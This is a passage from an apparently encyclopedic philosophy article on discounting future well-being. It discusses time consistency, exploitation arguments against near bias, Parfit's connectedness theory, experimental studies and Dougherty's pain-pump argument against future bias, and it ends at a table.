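The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights agree for the first three days, so we can't tell from the woman's choices between Tuesday and Wednesday which curve she has. Over longer delays they differ. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, uses the example of cleaning a house's gutters. With the hyperbolic weights above, doing it today seems twice as bad as doing it tomorrow, but doing it in 365 days seems only 1.003 times as bad as doing it in 366. When day 365 arrives, putting the job off looks very attractive again. The quasi-hyperbolic curve has one extra drop between today and tomorrow and is exponential after that, so it represents a special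 concern for the present and ordinary discounting of everything later.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's result assumes that the person applies the same curve every day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this assumption from two other conditions that economists had often run together. They are easiest to see in three questions that we could ask the woman:

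- On Monday: 6 today or 10 tomorrow?
- On Monday: 6 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday?
- On Tuesday: 6 today or 10 tomorrow?

Stationarity requires her two answers on Monday to match. At any one moment, her ranking may depend on the amounts and the time between the two rewards, but not on how far off they are. Time invariance requires her to choose between "today" and "tomorrow" in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. She measures every delay from the present, whatever the date. Time consistency requires her to rank Tuesday's 6 and Wednesday's 10 in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. The full definitions extend these requirements to all amounts and delays.

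Any two of the conditions imply the third. Each condition requires a different pair of the three answers to be the same, so if two conditions hold, all three answers are the same.

| Person | Monday: 6 today or 10 tomorrow | Monday: 6 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 6 today or 10 tomorrow | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, k = 1/2 every day | 6 | 6 | 6 | All three |
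| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 every day | 6 | 10 | 6 | Time invariance only |
| Same weights on Monday, more patient on Tuesday | 6 | 10 | 10 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential on both days, less patient on Tuesday | 10 | 10 | 6 | Stationarity only |

Authors use "stationarity" for different conditions. Halevy and Callender use it for the match between answers given at one time, while Ahmed, Richard Pettigrew and Podgorski use it for time invariance. When Podgorski asks whether rationality requires stationarity, he means whether a person's time weights must stay the same from day to day. In Halevy's sense, the question would be whether those weights must be exponential.

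Someone can violate stationarity without ever changing her ranking. Strotz gives special weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this weight doesn't change as the date approaches. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* makes a similar point with an example about wine, and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. A person could also discount by 5 per cent a year through the 2030s and by 10 per cent a year through the 2040s. Callender notes that this is consistent as long as she attaches the rates to those decades and not to her distance from them.

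The distinction also matters for groups. Suppose two friends have to share either the 6 or the 10. Both have exponential weights, one with k = 0.2 and the other with k = 0.8, so the first always prefers the 6 and the second the 10. They agree to use the average of their weights, which is 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.34 for the day after. On Monday they therefore prefer the 10 on Wednesday (3.4 against 3), but if they average again on Tuesday, they prefer the 6 that day (6 against 5). The pair is inconsistent, although neither friend has changed his mind. They can avoid this by keeping Monday's weights for each date, which means giving up time invariance. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, defend this possibility and argue that a time-invariant ranking is often a poor standard for a society.

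### Naive planners, sophisticated planners and people who bind themselves

A naive person doesn't foresee that her ranking will change. If the woman is naive, she plans on Monday to wait for Wednesday's 10, but on Tuesday she takes the 6. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. Economists call someone who does foresee the change sophisticated. She can either bind herself in advance or look for the best plan that she will actually follow.

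If she can't bind herself, she knows on Monday that she will choose the 6 on Tuesday, and she plans accordingly. She also refuses the dealer's first offer, because she foresees that she would pay him again the next day and end up with 2.85 instead of 3. So she pays both fees only if she is naive or doesn't know about the second offer.

But a dealer can still take one fee from her. Suppose she already has the ticket for Wednesday, and he announces on Monday that he will offer on Tuesday to exchange it for Tuesday's 6 at a price of 0.1. She knows she will accept. By Monday's weights, the exchange is worth 2.95 and keeping the Wednesday ticket is worth 3.33, so on Monday she would pay him 0.3 not to make the offer. She gets Wednesday's pleasure minus 0.3, whereas a person with exponential weights who preferred Wednesday would have ignored him and paid nothing.

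Foresight doesn't always lead to more pleasure, either. Suppose she can take 6 on Tuesday, or wait and take 10 on Wednesday, or wait again and take 19 on Thursday. On Tuesday these are worth 6, 5 and 6.33 to her. If she is naive, she waits for the 19, but on Wednesday it is worth only 9.5, so she takes the 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows on Tuesday that waiting will get her only the 10, which is worth 5 to her, so she takes the 6.

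Binding herself would solve the original problem. On Monday she would pay up to 0.33 for a Wednesday ticket that she couldn't exchange, and on Tuesday she would pay up to 1 to get out of it. Strotz opens his article with Odysseus, who asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He finds the same strategy in savings clubs that people join despite poor interest. He chose to receive his own university salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant earning less interest. He thinks the puzzle is why people don't bind themselves more often, and he answers that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

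Strotz, who first proved that only exponential weights are consistent, didn't conclude that everyone ought to have them. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account.

### What people choose

Most reviewers agree that human choices fit exponential weights badly. People typically become less impatient as both rewards move further into the future, and Podgorski cites work from 1992 and a 2016 study of many countries to support a roughly hyperbolic curve. But "hyperbolic" often just means "not exponential". Callender says that researchers have proposed scores of such curves and that none fits all the data. He also reports doubts about the popular explanation that a fast, emotional system pulls people away from the exponential choices of a slow, rational one.

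Many experiments ask people only once, about a near pair of rewards and a distant pair. If a person's answers differ, they violate stationarity, but whether she will later change her mind depends on time invariance, which a single session can't test. Halevy therefore questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia twice. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, with the earlier payment either immediate or four weeks away. They chose again four weeks later, when the earlier payment in the distant pair had become immediate. The table classifies the 117 students whose answers he analysed by the conditions their choices satisfied.

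| Conditions satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| None | 24 |

Nearly half of the students were time-consistent, or about 60 per cent if a difference of one dollar doesn't count. The standard hyperbolic account predicts time invariance without stationarity, with extra impatience for immediate rewards. Only 3 of the 117 students fitted it exactly, as did 5 of 59 in a second experiment. The 25 who satisfied only stationarity changed their minds over time, though they would have looked exponential in a single session.

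These results don't show that present bias is rare. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient about the same payments once the earlier one was immediate. But 18 of those 37 chose every immediate payment on at least one list, and Halevy suspects that they were short of cash. Choices about money are also a poor guide to choices about pleasure, since people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Halevy discusses a study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found inconsistent choices about effort but not about money, though he thinks a difference in procedure may explain the contrast.

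Distrust can also produce choices that look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a temporally neutral student thinks there is an even chance that the experimenter will disappear after today. He takes 6 today over 10 next week, because half of 10 is 5. But he prefers 10 in two weeks to 6 next week, because the risk affects both equally. If the experimenter comes back next week and he now trusts her, he still prefers the 10. His choices violate stationarity, though he has no pure time preference and never changes his ranking. Halevy gives this kind of uncertainty as one explanation for students who satisfied only time consistency.

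Pain is even harder to fit to a discount curve. A near-biased person should put it off, but in the astronaut study by Latham, Miller and Norton, almost half of the participants wanted a disliked meal sooner. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, found the same preference with real electric shocks to the hand, at delays of up to about fifteen minutes. Thirty-three participants chose the later shocks 29 per cent of the time, whereas someone who ignored timing would have chosen them half the time. They accepted the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices, and eight always chose the earlier shocks, however many there were.

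Story and colleagues explain this by dread. They add the unpleasantness of waiting for a future pain to its discounted badness. Suppose the woman faces 6 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, with her usual weights. Without dread, on Tuesday she would put it off, because the pains are worth −6 and −5. But if the extra day of waiting adds 2 units of dread, putting it off is worth −7, so she chooses the earlier pain. Dread is a bad experience, so a temporally neutral person would count it too, and we can infer little about the woman's time weights from her choice of earlier pain. Preferences also varied widely among the participants. Of the 25 whose choices the researchers could model, 12 preferred earlier shocks, 7 ignored timing, 4 preferred later ones, and 2 switched as the delay grew.

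Near bias extends to past events as well as future ones. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, asked whether people also care about how near a past event is. If people cared about nearness only for future events, that would support a hybrid view based on a metaphysical difference between past and future, but the results went against this pattern. The results also failed to support the simple neutralist explanation that a single mechanism produces both near bias and future bias. Greene and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms shape preferences about the past and the future differently.

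An exponential curve that falls into the future keeps rising into the past, so no single one can describe a weight that falls in both directions from the present. Callender points out that if the weight falls exponentially on each side of the present, rankings reverse again. If it halves with each day of distance, then on Monday the woman prefers Tuesday's 6 to Wednesday's 10 (3 against 2.5). On Thursday, when she can no longer choose, she would rather have had Wednesday's 10 (5 against 1.5).

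### Must the weights stay the same?

The dealer's second fee depends on the woman's weights on Tuesday, which her weights on Monday don't determine. Suppose she becomes more patient overnight, and on Tuesday gives the next day's pleasure a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. She then values Wednesday's 10 at 6.67 and keeps it. Podgorski uses this case to show that non-exponential weights make a person exploitable only if she keeps them. A critic could call only people who keep such weights irrational, but then he couldn't tell until Tuesday whether she was irrational on Monday. He could criticize her on Monday if he claimed that rationality also requires time invariance, because she would then be at fault whether she kept her weights or changed them.

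Ahmed defends this requirement by pointing out that, to stick to Monday's ranking of all later days without it, she must give tomorrow a weight of 1/2 on Monday, 2/3 on Tuesday, 3/4 on Wednesday and so on. Ahmed asks why the time she has already lived should make her care more about her future. Podgorski replies that she needn't think it should, because if several sets of weights are permissible, she can move from one to another without a reason. Pettigrew suggests that if there is a reason, it may be something other than the date, for instance that she is more closely connected to her next day's self on some days than on others.

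This reply is convincing only if time weights are a matter of permissible taste, which the neutralist denies. But the neutralist can't appeal to neutrality to support time invariance here, because the exploitation argument is supposed to work against people who don't accept neutrality.

The argument also doesn't directly challenge exponential near bias. Callender regards exponential discounting as a form of temporal neutrality, because an exponential discounter ranks dated outcomes the same way whatever time it is now. Yet with k = 1/2 she always prefers 6 units today to 10 tomorrow, and Sidgwick would hardly have called that neutral. Callender accepts that a stricter neutrality would rule out all discounting. The argument could still count against near bias indirectly, if the best reasons for the bias support only weights that aren't exponential. Ahmed argues that this is true of the proposal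 that we should care less about later selves who are less connected to us.

### Judging one moment at a time

Defenders of time-slice rationality, such as Brian Hedden, hold that rational requirements apply only to a person's attitudes at a single moment. Podgorski reports two of Hedden's arguments. First, many philosophers think that what is rational for someone depends only on her own perspective, and her perspective now doesn't include what she thought yesterday or will think tomorrow. Second, a requirement that links different times applies only if the same person exists at both. Suppose a machine scans the woman on Monday, destroys her body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the duplicate is the same person, but Hedden thinks we can tell whether it chooses rationally on Tuesday without settling that.

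If Hedden is right, rationality requires neither time invariance nor immunity to exploitation. On Monday the woman trades something she values at 3 for something she values at 3.33, and on Tuesday she makes an even better trade. Hedden and Isaac Levi add that she never controls both decisions at once. If she could make both on Monday, she would accept the first offer and refuse the second, and the dealer would get only one fee. Strotz similarly compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next eldest takes over. Each head of the family may divide the money differently without making a mistake.

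But time-slice rationality doesn't excuse everyone who pays twice. If the woman has good evidence on Monday that she will exchange the ticket back on Tuesday, buying it on Monday is a mistake, because she is paying for something she should expect to give up. A time-slice theorist can criticize her without comparing her preferences on different days. The sophisticated woman who pays the dealer to withdraw his offer is a better test of the view. She predicts her later choice correctly and does the best she can each day, yet she pays for something that a consistent person gets free. Two neighbours with different tastes could lose money in the same way without either being irrational. A critic has to explain why this is worse when the two are Monday's and Tuesday's stages of one woman, and can't just point out that she loses money.

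### Preferences that change

If being exploitable over time were always irrational, most changes of taste would be irrational. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday would pay to exchange an orange for an apple, and the next day pay to change back. A woman who cares most about her career until she has a child, and then cares more about her family, is exploitable in the same way. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences has made such cases prominent, and few philosophers think that these changes are irrational in themselves. With time weights, a change can instead prevent exploitation, since becoming more patient saves the woman from the dealer.

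A critic might reply that the new mother has changed what she values, whereas the near-biased woman loses money through an attitude that stays the same. This difference is real, but it also means that exploitability isn't what makes someone irrational. The critic needs to explain why losing money through a constant attitude is worse than losing it through a changing one.

Pettigrew defends exploitable preferences directly. As Podgorski explains his view, being exploitable is a sign of irrationality only if some other set of preferences would serve the person better from all her actual points of view, however things turn out. Becoming temporally neutral would protect the woman from the dealer. But suppose there is no dealer, and on Tuesday she chooses between 6 that day and 10 the next. If she were neutral, she would take the 10. On Tuesday she actually values that 10 at only 5, so neutrality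 would serve her worse by her actual preferences that day. Any other replacement for her preferences would also serve her worse in some situation.

This test seems too lenient. The person whose preferences among apples, oranges and bananas run in a circle also passes it, although philosophers usually regard circular preferences as the clearest case of irrationality. If he gave up his preference for bananas over apples, he would choose an apple when offered just those two, and his actual preferences rank the apple lower. Other ways of breaking the circle would also lead to choices that his actual preferences rank lower. Pettigrew could say that circular preferences are defective at a single moment and need no test of this kind. Even so, the test doesn't explain why other exploitable preferences are all right. It shows only that replacing them would lead to choices that are worse by their own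 standards.

### What a near-biased person must endorse now

Podgorski thinks that a different version of the argument is more promising. He calls it Kantian, because in Kant's ethics a person who acts on a principle must be able to accept that everyone acts on it. His version asks the near-biased person to accept only her own future preferences. It runs, slightly shortened, like this:

1. A near-biased person who keeps the same non-exponential weights is exploitable.
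2. A near-biased person is committed to endorsing, now, the preferences she would have if she kept her weights.
3. It is irrational to endorse preferences that make one exploitable.
4. So a near-biased person whose weights aren't exponential is irrational.

The fault now lies in what she is committed to on Monday, so a critic can identify it without seeing what happens on Tuesday, and a defender of time-slice rationality can accept the argument. The argument also doesn't condemn ordinary changes of preference. A young woman devoted to her career can regard her later interest in family life as weakness, and when she is older she can regard her earlier ambition as a mistake, but at neither age does she endorse both sets of preferences. The near-biased woman can't easily dismiss her impatience on Tuesday as foolish, because on Monday she is impatient in the same way about Monday's pleasures.

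Podgorski admits that he hasn't said what endorsing a preference is. It can't be believing that the preference is rational, because someone with good evidence, such as the testimony of thoughtful experts, could rationally believe that exploitable preferences are rational even if they aren't. It also can't be wanting to have the preference. On Monday the woman gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, so she would like to wake up on Tuesday giving tomorrow two-thirds of the weight of today. If she still gives tomorrow only half the weight of today, she will take the 6, which she doesn't want on Monday. Her near bias therefore gives her a reason to hope that she won't have the same weights on Tuesday.

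She could use this point to reject the second premise. She cares about what is near to her now, and she may not have to approve of a similar concern on Tuesday, just as a chess player who wants to win does not have to approve of her opponent's wish to win. The comparison is imperfect, because she will be the one choosing on Tuesday, and she will defend her choice with the same words she uses on Monday. But if the critic says that she must therefore stand by those words on both days, he is relying on the unity of a person over time, which the argument was not supposed to assume.

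## Caring less about a distant future self

A near-biased person may defend her preference by pointing out that she will probably share fewer memories, beliefs and values with herself in forty years than with herself next week. If her special interest in her own future depends on such ties, she could be less concerned about the later self without thinking that time itself matters.

### The Cure

Jeff McMahan supports this idea with a 2002 case called the Cure, which Podgorski quotes. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years, though without pain or disability. A treatment would let you live to about eighty, but it would erase all your memories and give you a very different character and values. Those sixty years would be happy and, on their own, better than your whole life without the treatment. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that it is rational to accept.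 His explanation is that the later years count for less because so little would connect you with the person living them.

The discount has to be large to justify refusing the treatment. Suppose every year in either future is equally good, and each year after the treatment has a weight of c. Then you should refuse only if 60c is less than 5, which means c must be below 1/12.

The theory behind the explanation is Parfit's, and Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, sets it out in detail. A direct connection holds between you now and you later if, for example, you later remember what you now see, carry out what you now intend, or still believe what you now believe. Connectedness is a matter of how many such connections there are. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. They are continuous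 if a chain of strongly connected stages links them. You can therefore be continuous with yourself at eighty although few direct connections remain. Parfit's argument runs:

1. Connectedness is one of the two relations that give a person reason for special concern about her own future. The other is continuity.
2. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree.
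3. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
4. So a person can rationally care less about her more distant future.

McMahan and Pettigrew defend similar views but emphasize different connections. McMahan includes the link between a desire and the later experience of fulfilling it, and Pettigrew includes the link formed when one stage of a person benefits from a sacrifice made by another stage of that person.

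Parfit acknowledged that this supports a discount for weakening connections, not for time itself. Connections do not always weaken with time. Podgorski imagines someone about to go through a hormonal disturbance that will change his personality for a week. He is more closely connected to himself next month than to himself tomorrow, so on this theory he should care less about the nearer self. The same is true of a student who is about to spend a few years as an extreme socialist before returning to her present opinions. The theory also implies that someone with Alzheimer's disease should discount the future steeply, while someone who never changes much should hardly discount it at all.

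Podgorski also questions the second step. If you will have forgotten your schooldays and changed your politics, it isn't obvious why your toothache then should matter less. People also share memories and values with others to varying degrees, but few would say a stranger's suffering matters less because he disagrees with them.

### Jekyll's operation

Podgorski would take the Cure himself, as long as it was clear that he would survive it. The condition matters because a reader who suspects the treatment would replace her with someone else has a reason to refuse it that is unrelated to discounting. Other readers may think a life broken into two unrelated parts is worse as a whole, however good each part is.

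Podgorski's preferred explanation is that it is rational to favour the goals one has now over goals one doesn't. At twenty you may want to finish a piece of work and spend your remaining time with people you love while you still remember them. Five years would let you do that. After the treatment you would have other projects and love other people, but you don't want those things now. Parfit defended a stronger principle, on which a person rationally tries to satisfy only her present desires. Podgorski's weaker principle is also controversial, but it can explain people's reluctance as long as they find it plausible.

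This explanation and Parfit's differ about pleasure and pain. If you now want your whole life to be pleasant, your present goals already include the pleasures of your later self, however unlike you she is. Podgorski uses a case called the Hyde Pill to separate the two explanations. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day, after which they will gradually return. He can have the operation the day before he takes the pill, when it will last one hour, or while the pill is affecting him, when it will last two.

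If pain under the pill had a weight of 1/12, two hours of it would count as only a sixth of an hour, and Jekyll should choose the longer operation. Any weight below one half gives the same result. Podgorski thinks Jekyll clearly should choose the single hour, and Jekyll's present goal of avoiding pain supports that choice.

A defender of Parfit could reply that Jekyll's memories and character must survive somewhere in his brain, because they come back. He may therefore be more closely connected to himself under the pill than the patient in the Cure is to her later self. But that patient would face the same choice if she accepted the treatment and also needed an operation that would last one hour if she had it before the treatment and two if she had it afterwards. Choosing two hours still looks like a mistake, at least if she is sure that she will be the one in pain.

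Pettigrew has a different reason for discounting. Critics often say that utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximize everyone's welfare impartially, alienates people from their own projects by making them serve the general good. Pettigrew thinks temporal neutrality similarly alienates a person from her present concerns by giving equal weight to later selves who don't share them. Podgorski answers that utilitarianism would be no less alienating if it gave extra weight to people who resemble you, because you would still have to abandon your projects for theirs.

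He adds that a future self may keep your love of philosophy and acquire a passion for underwater hockey. Making sacrifices now for the hockey might feel alienating, but making them for the philosophy wouldn't. So a discount that responds to alienation should apply to particular concerns, not to everything that happens to a later self. Hardly anyone stops caring about her own pleasure and pain, so such a discount would give little support to near bias about them.

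### Memories fade faster than character

Ahmed argues that even if connectedness justifies a discount, the discount won't be exponential. He compares a person to a block of metal made half of polonium, which decays quickly, and half of uranium, which decays slowly. The block loses atoms rapidly at first, then more slowly once most of the remaining original atoms are uranium. A person's connections to her future self also fade at different rates. For example, her memory of what she had for lunch fades sooner than her temperament or ambitions.

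In Ahmed's deliberately unrealistic example, Alice loses half of her present memories and a fifth of her present character traits each day. Memories and traits matter equally as connections to her future self, so she weights each future day by the average of the fractions of each that remain.

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Time weight | Share of the previous day's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
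| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.319 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.236 | 0.74 |

The numbers in the last column rise towards 0.8 as the memories disappear. With exponential weights, they would all be the same. Suppose Alice can have 7 units of pleasure on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. On Sunday she prefers the 10 (3.19 against 3.12), but on Tuesday she prefers the 7 (7 against 6.5). If she discounts the same way every day, she can be exploited.

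If Alice also gives weight to continuity, her weights would not be exponential even if all her connections faded at the same rate, because continuity works like a connection that never fades while she lives. She could instead weight each future day by how confident she is that someone continuous with her will be alive then. That discount may well be exponential, but it reflects uncertainty about survival and would vanish if she were certain of surviving.

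People don't know how fast their memories and traits fade, so one might object that no one could discount in this way. Ahmed replies that Parfit's claim is about how people ought to care, and that Alice needs to know only that some of her connections last longer than others. She could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient as time passes, but connectedness gives her no reason to. As she loses old memories she forms new ones, so in June she may be as closely connected to her self a week later as she was in January.

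Podgorski considers the mathematics unnecessary. If two people are changing at the same rate and one of them develops Alzheimer's disease, their justified discounts will differ from then on, so they can't both keep a constant rate. Ahmed's model is still useful because it shows that the problem arises even when nobody expects any upheaval.

His conclusion that the discount is irrational depends on how bad it is to be exploitable. A follower of Parfit can compare a woman at thirty and the same woman at seventy to two people who disagree. The comparison is less convincing for a person on Sunday and the same person on Tuesday, unless people change as fast as Alice does.

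### Favouring the selves one is close to

Most people think a parent may give more weight to her own child than to a stranger. Dale Dorsey proposed in 2019 that a person may likewise favour the parts of her life with which she has the closest bonds. In *Should We Delay Gratification?*, Dorsey says these will often be the near parts, because people interact more with their near-future selves and feel more affection for selves who still pursue their present projects. The argument permits near bias in people who have such bonds but doesn't require it of everyone.

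Dorsey accepts temporal neutrality, but he presents the argument because he thinks the usual reply to it fails. Brink says that a sacrifice now for a benefit later is reasonable because the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit, so she is automatically compensated. But this reply assumes that an equal benefit in thirty years is enough to make up for a loss today. A near-biased person denies that, even though she accepts that she will get the benefit.

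Podgorski objects that the reasons that justify partiality towards other people are mostly absent from a person's relation to her future selves. Children may owe their parents for raising them, but a person's future selves have done nothing for her yet. Friends have shared experiences and made implicit promises, but she has shared no more with her self next week than with her self in thirty years. Some goods can come only from a friend or a parent, but pleasure can come from other sources too.

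Dorsey could say that caring deeply about someone is itself a reason to favour them. But if caring just means giving someone's interests extra weight, the same argument would justify favouring people with green eyes, for anyone who happened to do so. If caring means something like love, it is a better reason, but the fact that people take pleasures early doesn't show that they love their near selves more than their distant ones.

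Sung argues that because we discount our own distant future, there is a point beyond which we morally ought to care more about other people's present well-being than about our own distant well-being. Someone who defends near bias by saying that her distant self is almost a stranger has little reason to object if other people have a stronger claim on her savings than that distant self does.

### Do people who feel less connected discount more?

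People sometimes treat their future selves the way they treat other people. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010) describes an experiment by Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy in which participants decided how much of an unpleasant liquid someone would drink for science. Participants assigned similar amounts to themselves next semester and to the next participant, but less to themselves that day. The experiment didn't measure psychological connectedness, so it can't show why they chose this way.

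Bartels and Rips asked 39 students to rate from 0 to 100 how connected they were to themselves in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The students also said, for example, how much money in five years would be worth as much to them as $180 in one year. Within each student's answers, money lost value faster over the periods when connectedness fell more. The median correlation between the fall in connectedness and patience was −0.65. In a second study, with 28 students, the median correlation was between −0.36 and −0.45 for money and about −0.4 for extra good days at work, which people can't save for later.

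But when Bartels and Rips compared different students over the same delay, they found almost no relation between connectedness and impatience, as Shane Frederick had in 2003. The correlation within each person isn't strong evidence of a cause either because, as Bartels and Rips point out, connectedness and impatience both change quickly at first and slowly later, as do many other things. In a follow-up with equal periods of seven years, the median correlation was −0.34. When participants directly rated the connection between their selves at the start and end of each period, the median correlation was −0.11 and not significant.

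The researchers therefore turned to stories, in which they could control when a person changes. Students read about six characters, each of whom would go through an upheaval, such as a religious conversion or a return from being kidnapped, in 10, 20 or 30 years. They then chose between payments as if they were that character, for example $1,650 in 5 years or $4,740 in 15. Rated connectedness fell by 35 points over periods with an upheaval and by 8 over the others. Patience, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 2.86 over periods with an upheaval and 3.18 over the others. Each point on the scale corresponds to one choice out of three, so an upheaval led to roughly one extra impatient choice in nine.

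An upheaval might also make people want money less or make them less likely to receive it. In another experiment, Bartels and Rips chose events that an earlier group had rated as having similar effects on the desire for money, and they also accounted for the chance of being paid. The difference in patience shrank (2.96 against 3.11) but remained significant.

People's present aims could explain these results as well as Parfit's theory does. Someone who expects a religious conversion may want the money before he converts so that he can spend it on what he values now. After converting, he may want money just as much, but for other purposes. A better test would use pleasures or pains that serve no project, as the Hyde Pill does.

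In *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, Urminsky and Bartels report an experiment with real rewards. Graduating students read either that graduation greatly changes a person's identity or that identity stays stable. They then made choices in a lottery between a $120 gift certificate in a week and one worth up to $240 in a year. Those who had read about change chose the early certificate more often. Urminsky and Bartels cite several other studies with similar results. They also suggest that connectedness may partly explain hyperbolic discounting, because connectedness, like the value people place on delayed rewards, falls steeply at first. If so, the theory partly explains impatience by predicting a pattern that Ahmed considers irrational.

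Later evidence gives less support to the idea that people discount the future because they feel less connected to their future selves. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, questioned 461 American adults aged 18 to 96 about delays from six months to ten years. Hyperbolic curves best fitted both discounting and the feeling of connection, and both curves were flatter in older people. But people whose feeling of connection faded faster did not discount significantly more, and differences in connection did not account for the effect of age on discounting.

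The studies also may not measure what Parfit had in mind. According to Urminsky and Bartels, changes that people expect and want do little to weaken their sense of remaining the same person. A student who hopes to become wiser and calmer may feel closely connected to a later self who shares few of her present traits. On Parfit's account, she would still have grounds to care less about that self.

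### Last week and next week

Connectedness offers little support for future bias, since it fades into the past as well as the future. Suppose the weight given to pain falls to 0.9 one day away in either direction. For Parfit's hospital patient, ten hours of pain yesterday then count as −9 and one hour later today counts as about −1, so he should hope that the operation is still to come.

People's own judgments suggest a similar symmetry. In Lu and Loeckenhoff's sample, people who felt their connection to future selves fade quickly tended to feel the same about past selves. *Age Differences in Self-Continuity in the German Socioeconomic Panel* (Loeckenhoff and Gerstorf, 2020) notes that, in earlier research, age affected people's sense of connection to their past and future selves in much the same way.

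Counting the connections between selves does not take their direction into account. Deriving future bias from those connections would also require Karhu's claim that people should care only about the selves who depend on them.

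## Pills and shocks that make a future-biased person suffer more

The near-biased woman paid the ticket dealer twice because she could act on her preferences on both days. A future-biased patient seems safe from such losses. On Wednesday she may wish she had had the longer operation on Tuesday, but by then she can't choose it. In a passage that Podgorski quotes, the philosopher Dan Moller concluded in 2002 that the bias is "essentially a matter of our attitudes and not our actions". People choose only among present and future events, so they can never choose the worse of two experiences on the grounds that it is past. If Moller was right, future bias never leaves people worse off, and nobody can argue against it by citing the actions it causes.

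Dougherty (2011) avoided this problem in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*. A patient who can't remember whether she has had her operation faces a gamble, and future bias affects which outcome she considers bad. If she is also risk-averse, she will make choices that a patient who is neutral between past and future wouldn't.

### Two pills

On Monday a patient enters hospital for one of two equally likely courses of surgery, and nobody tells her which she will have. The early course is a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday and a painful one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a single painful three-hour operation on Thursday. She forgets any operation for several days afterward, but she can always check what day it is on a calendar by her bed.

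On Monday a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday he offers her another pill with nearly the opposite effects. Each pill works only if she takes it on the day he offers it. The table gives the change in Thursday's pain, in minutes.

| | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both pills |
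|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | −29 | +30 | +1 |
| Late course | +31 | −30 | +1 |

If she takes both, she has an extra minute of pain on Thursday whichever course she is on, and she gets nothing in return. Dougherty calls a person who would take both a "pain pump". The name comes from the money pump, a person with circular preferences who pays for a series of trades that leaves him with what he had at the start. Dougherty argues that anyone who is both future-biased and risk-averse is a pain pump.

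He means a particular kind of risk aversion. Suppose a gamble has two equally likely results, one good and one bad. A person is robustly risk-averse if she would accept at least a slightly worse average in exchange for any reduction in the gap between the two results. For example, she might exchange a lottery ticket that pays either $20 or nothing for one that pays either $10.90 or $8.90. The gap shrinks from $20 to $2, and the average falls from $10 to $9.90.

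Dougherty supposes that the patient would accept one more minute of expected pain to narrow the gap by an hour. The exact amount doesn't matter. If she would accept only ten more seconds, the doctor could offer a Monday pill that takes away 29 minutes and 50 seconds or adds 30 minutes and 10 seconds, and she would end up with ten extra seconds of pain.

On Monday all the pain is still to come. She faces 300 minutes on the early course or 180 on the late one, so the average is 240 and the gap is 120. Monday's pill changes the two amounts to 271 and 211. The average rises by one minute and the gap falls to 60, so she takes it.

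By Wednesday, the four hours of pain on Tuesday are past, if she had them. Suppose she is absolutely future-biased and gives them no weight. She now has 31 minutes of pain ahead of her if she is on the early course and 211 if she is on the late one, so the early course, which was the worse result on Monday, is now the better one. Wednesday's pill changes the amounts to 61 and 181, which narrows the gap from 180 minutes to 120 and leaves the average the same. Because the pill reduces her risk without raising the average, she takes it too. Having insured herself against the early course on Monday, she now insures herself against the late one.

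A neutral patient who is equally averse to risk takes only Monday's pill. On Wednesday she still counts Tuesday's operation, so her possible totals are 271 and 211 minutes of pain. She refuses Wednesday's pill because it would widen the gap, changing the totals to 301 and 181. Monday's pill adds a minute to her expected pain, but it lastingly reduces her risk.

### Why foresight doesn't help

A near-biased woman who foresaw that she would pay the dealer to reverse the exchange could protect herself by refusing his first offer. But Dougherty's patient can know about both pills from the start and still take both. The next table shows how many minutes of pain she takes into account on each day, first for the early course, then for the late one.

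| Pills she takes | Counted on Monday | Counted on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 or 180 | 60 or 180 |
| Monday's only | 271 or 211 | 31 or 211 |
| Wednesday's only | 330 or 150 | 90 or 150 |
| Both | 301 or 181 | 61 or 181 |

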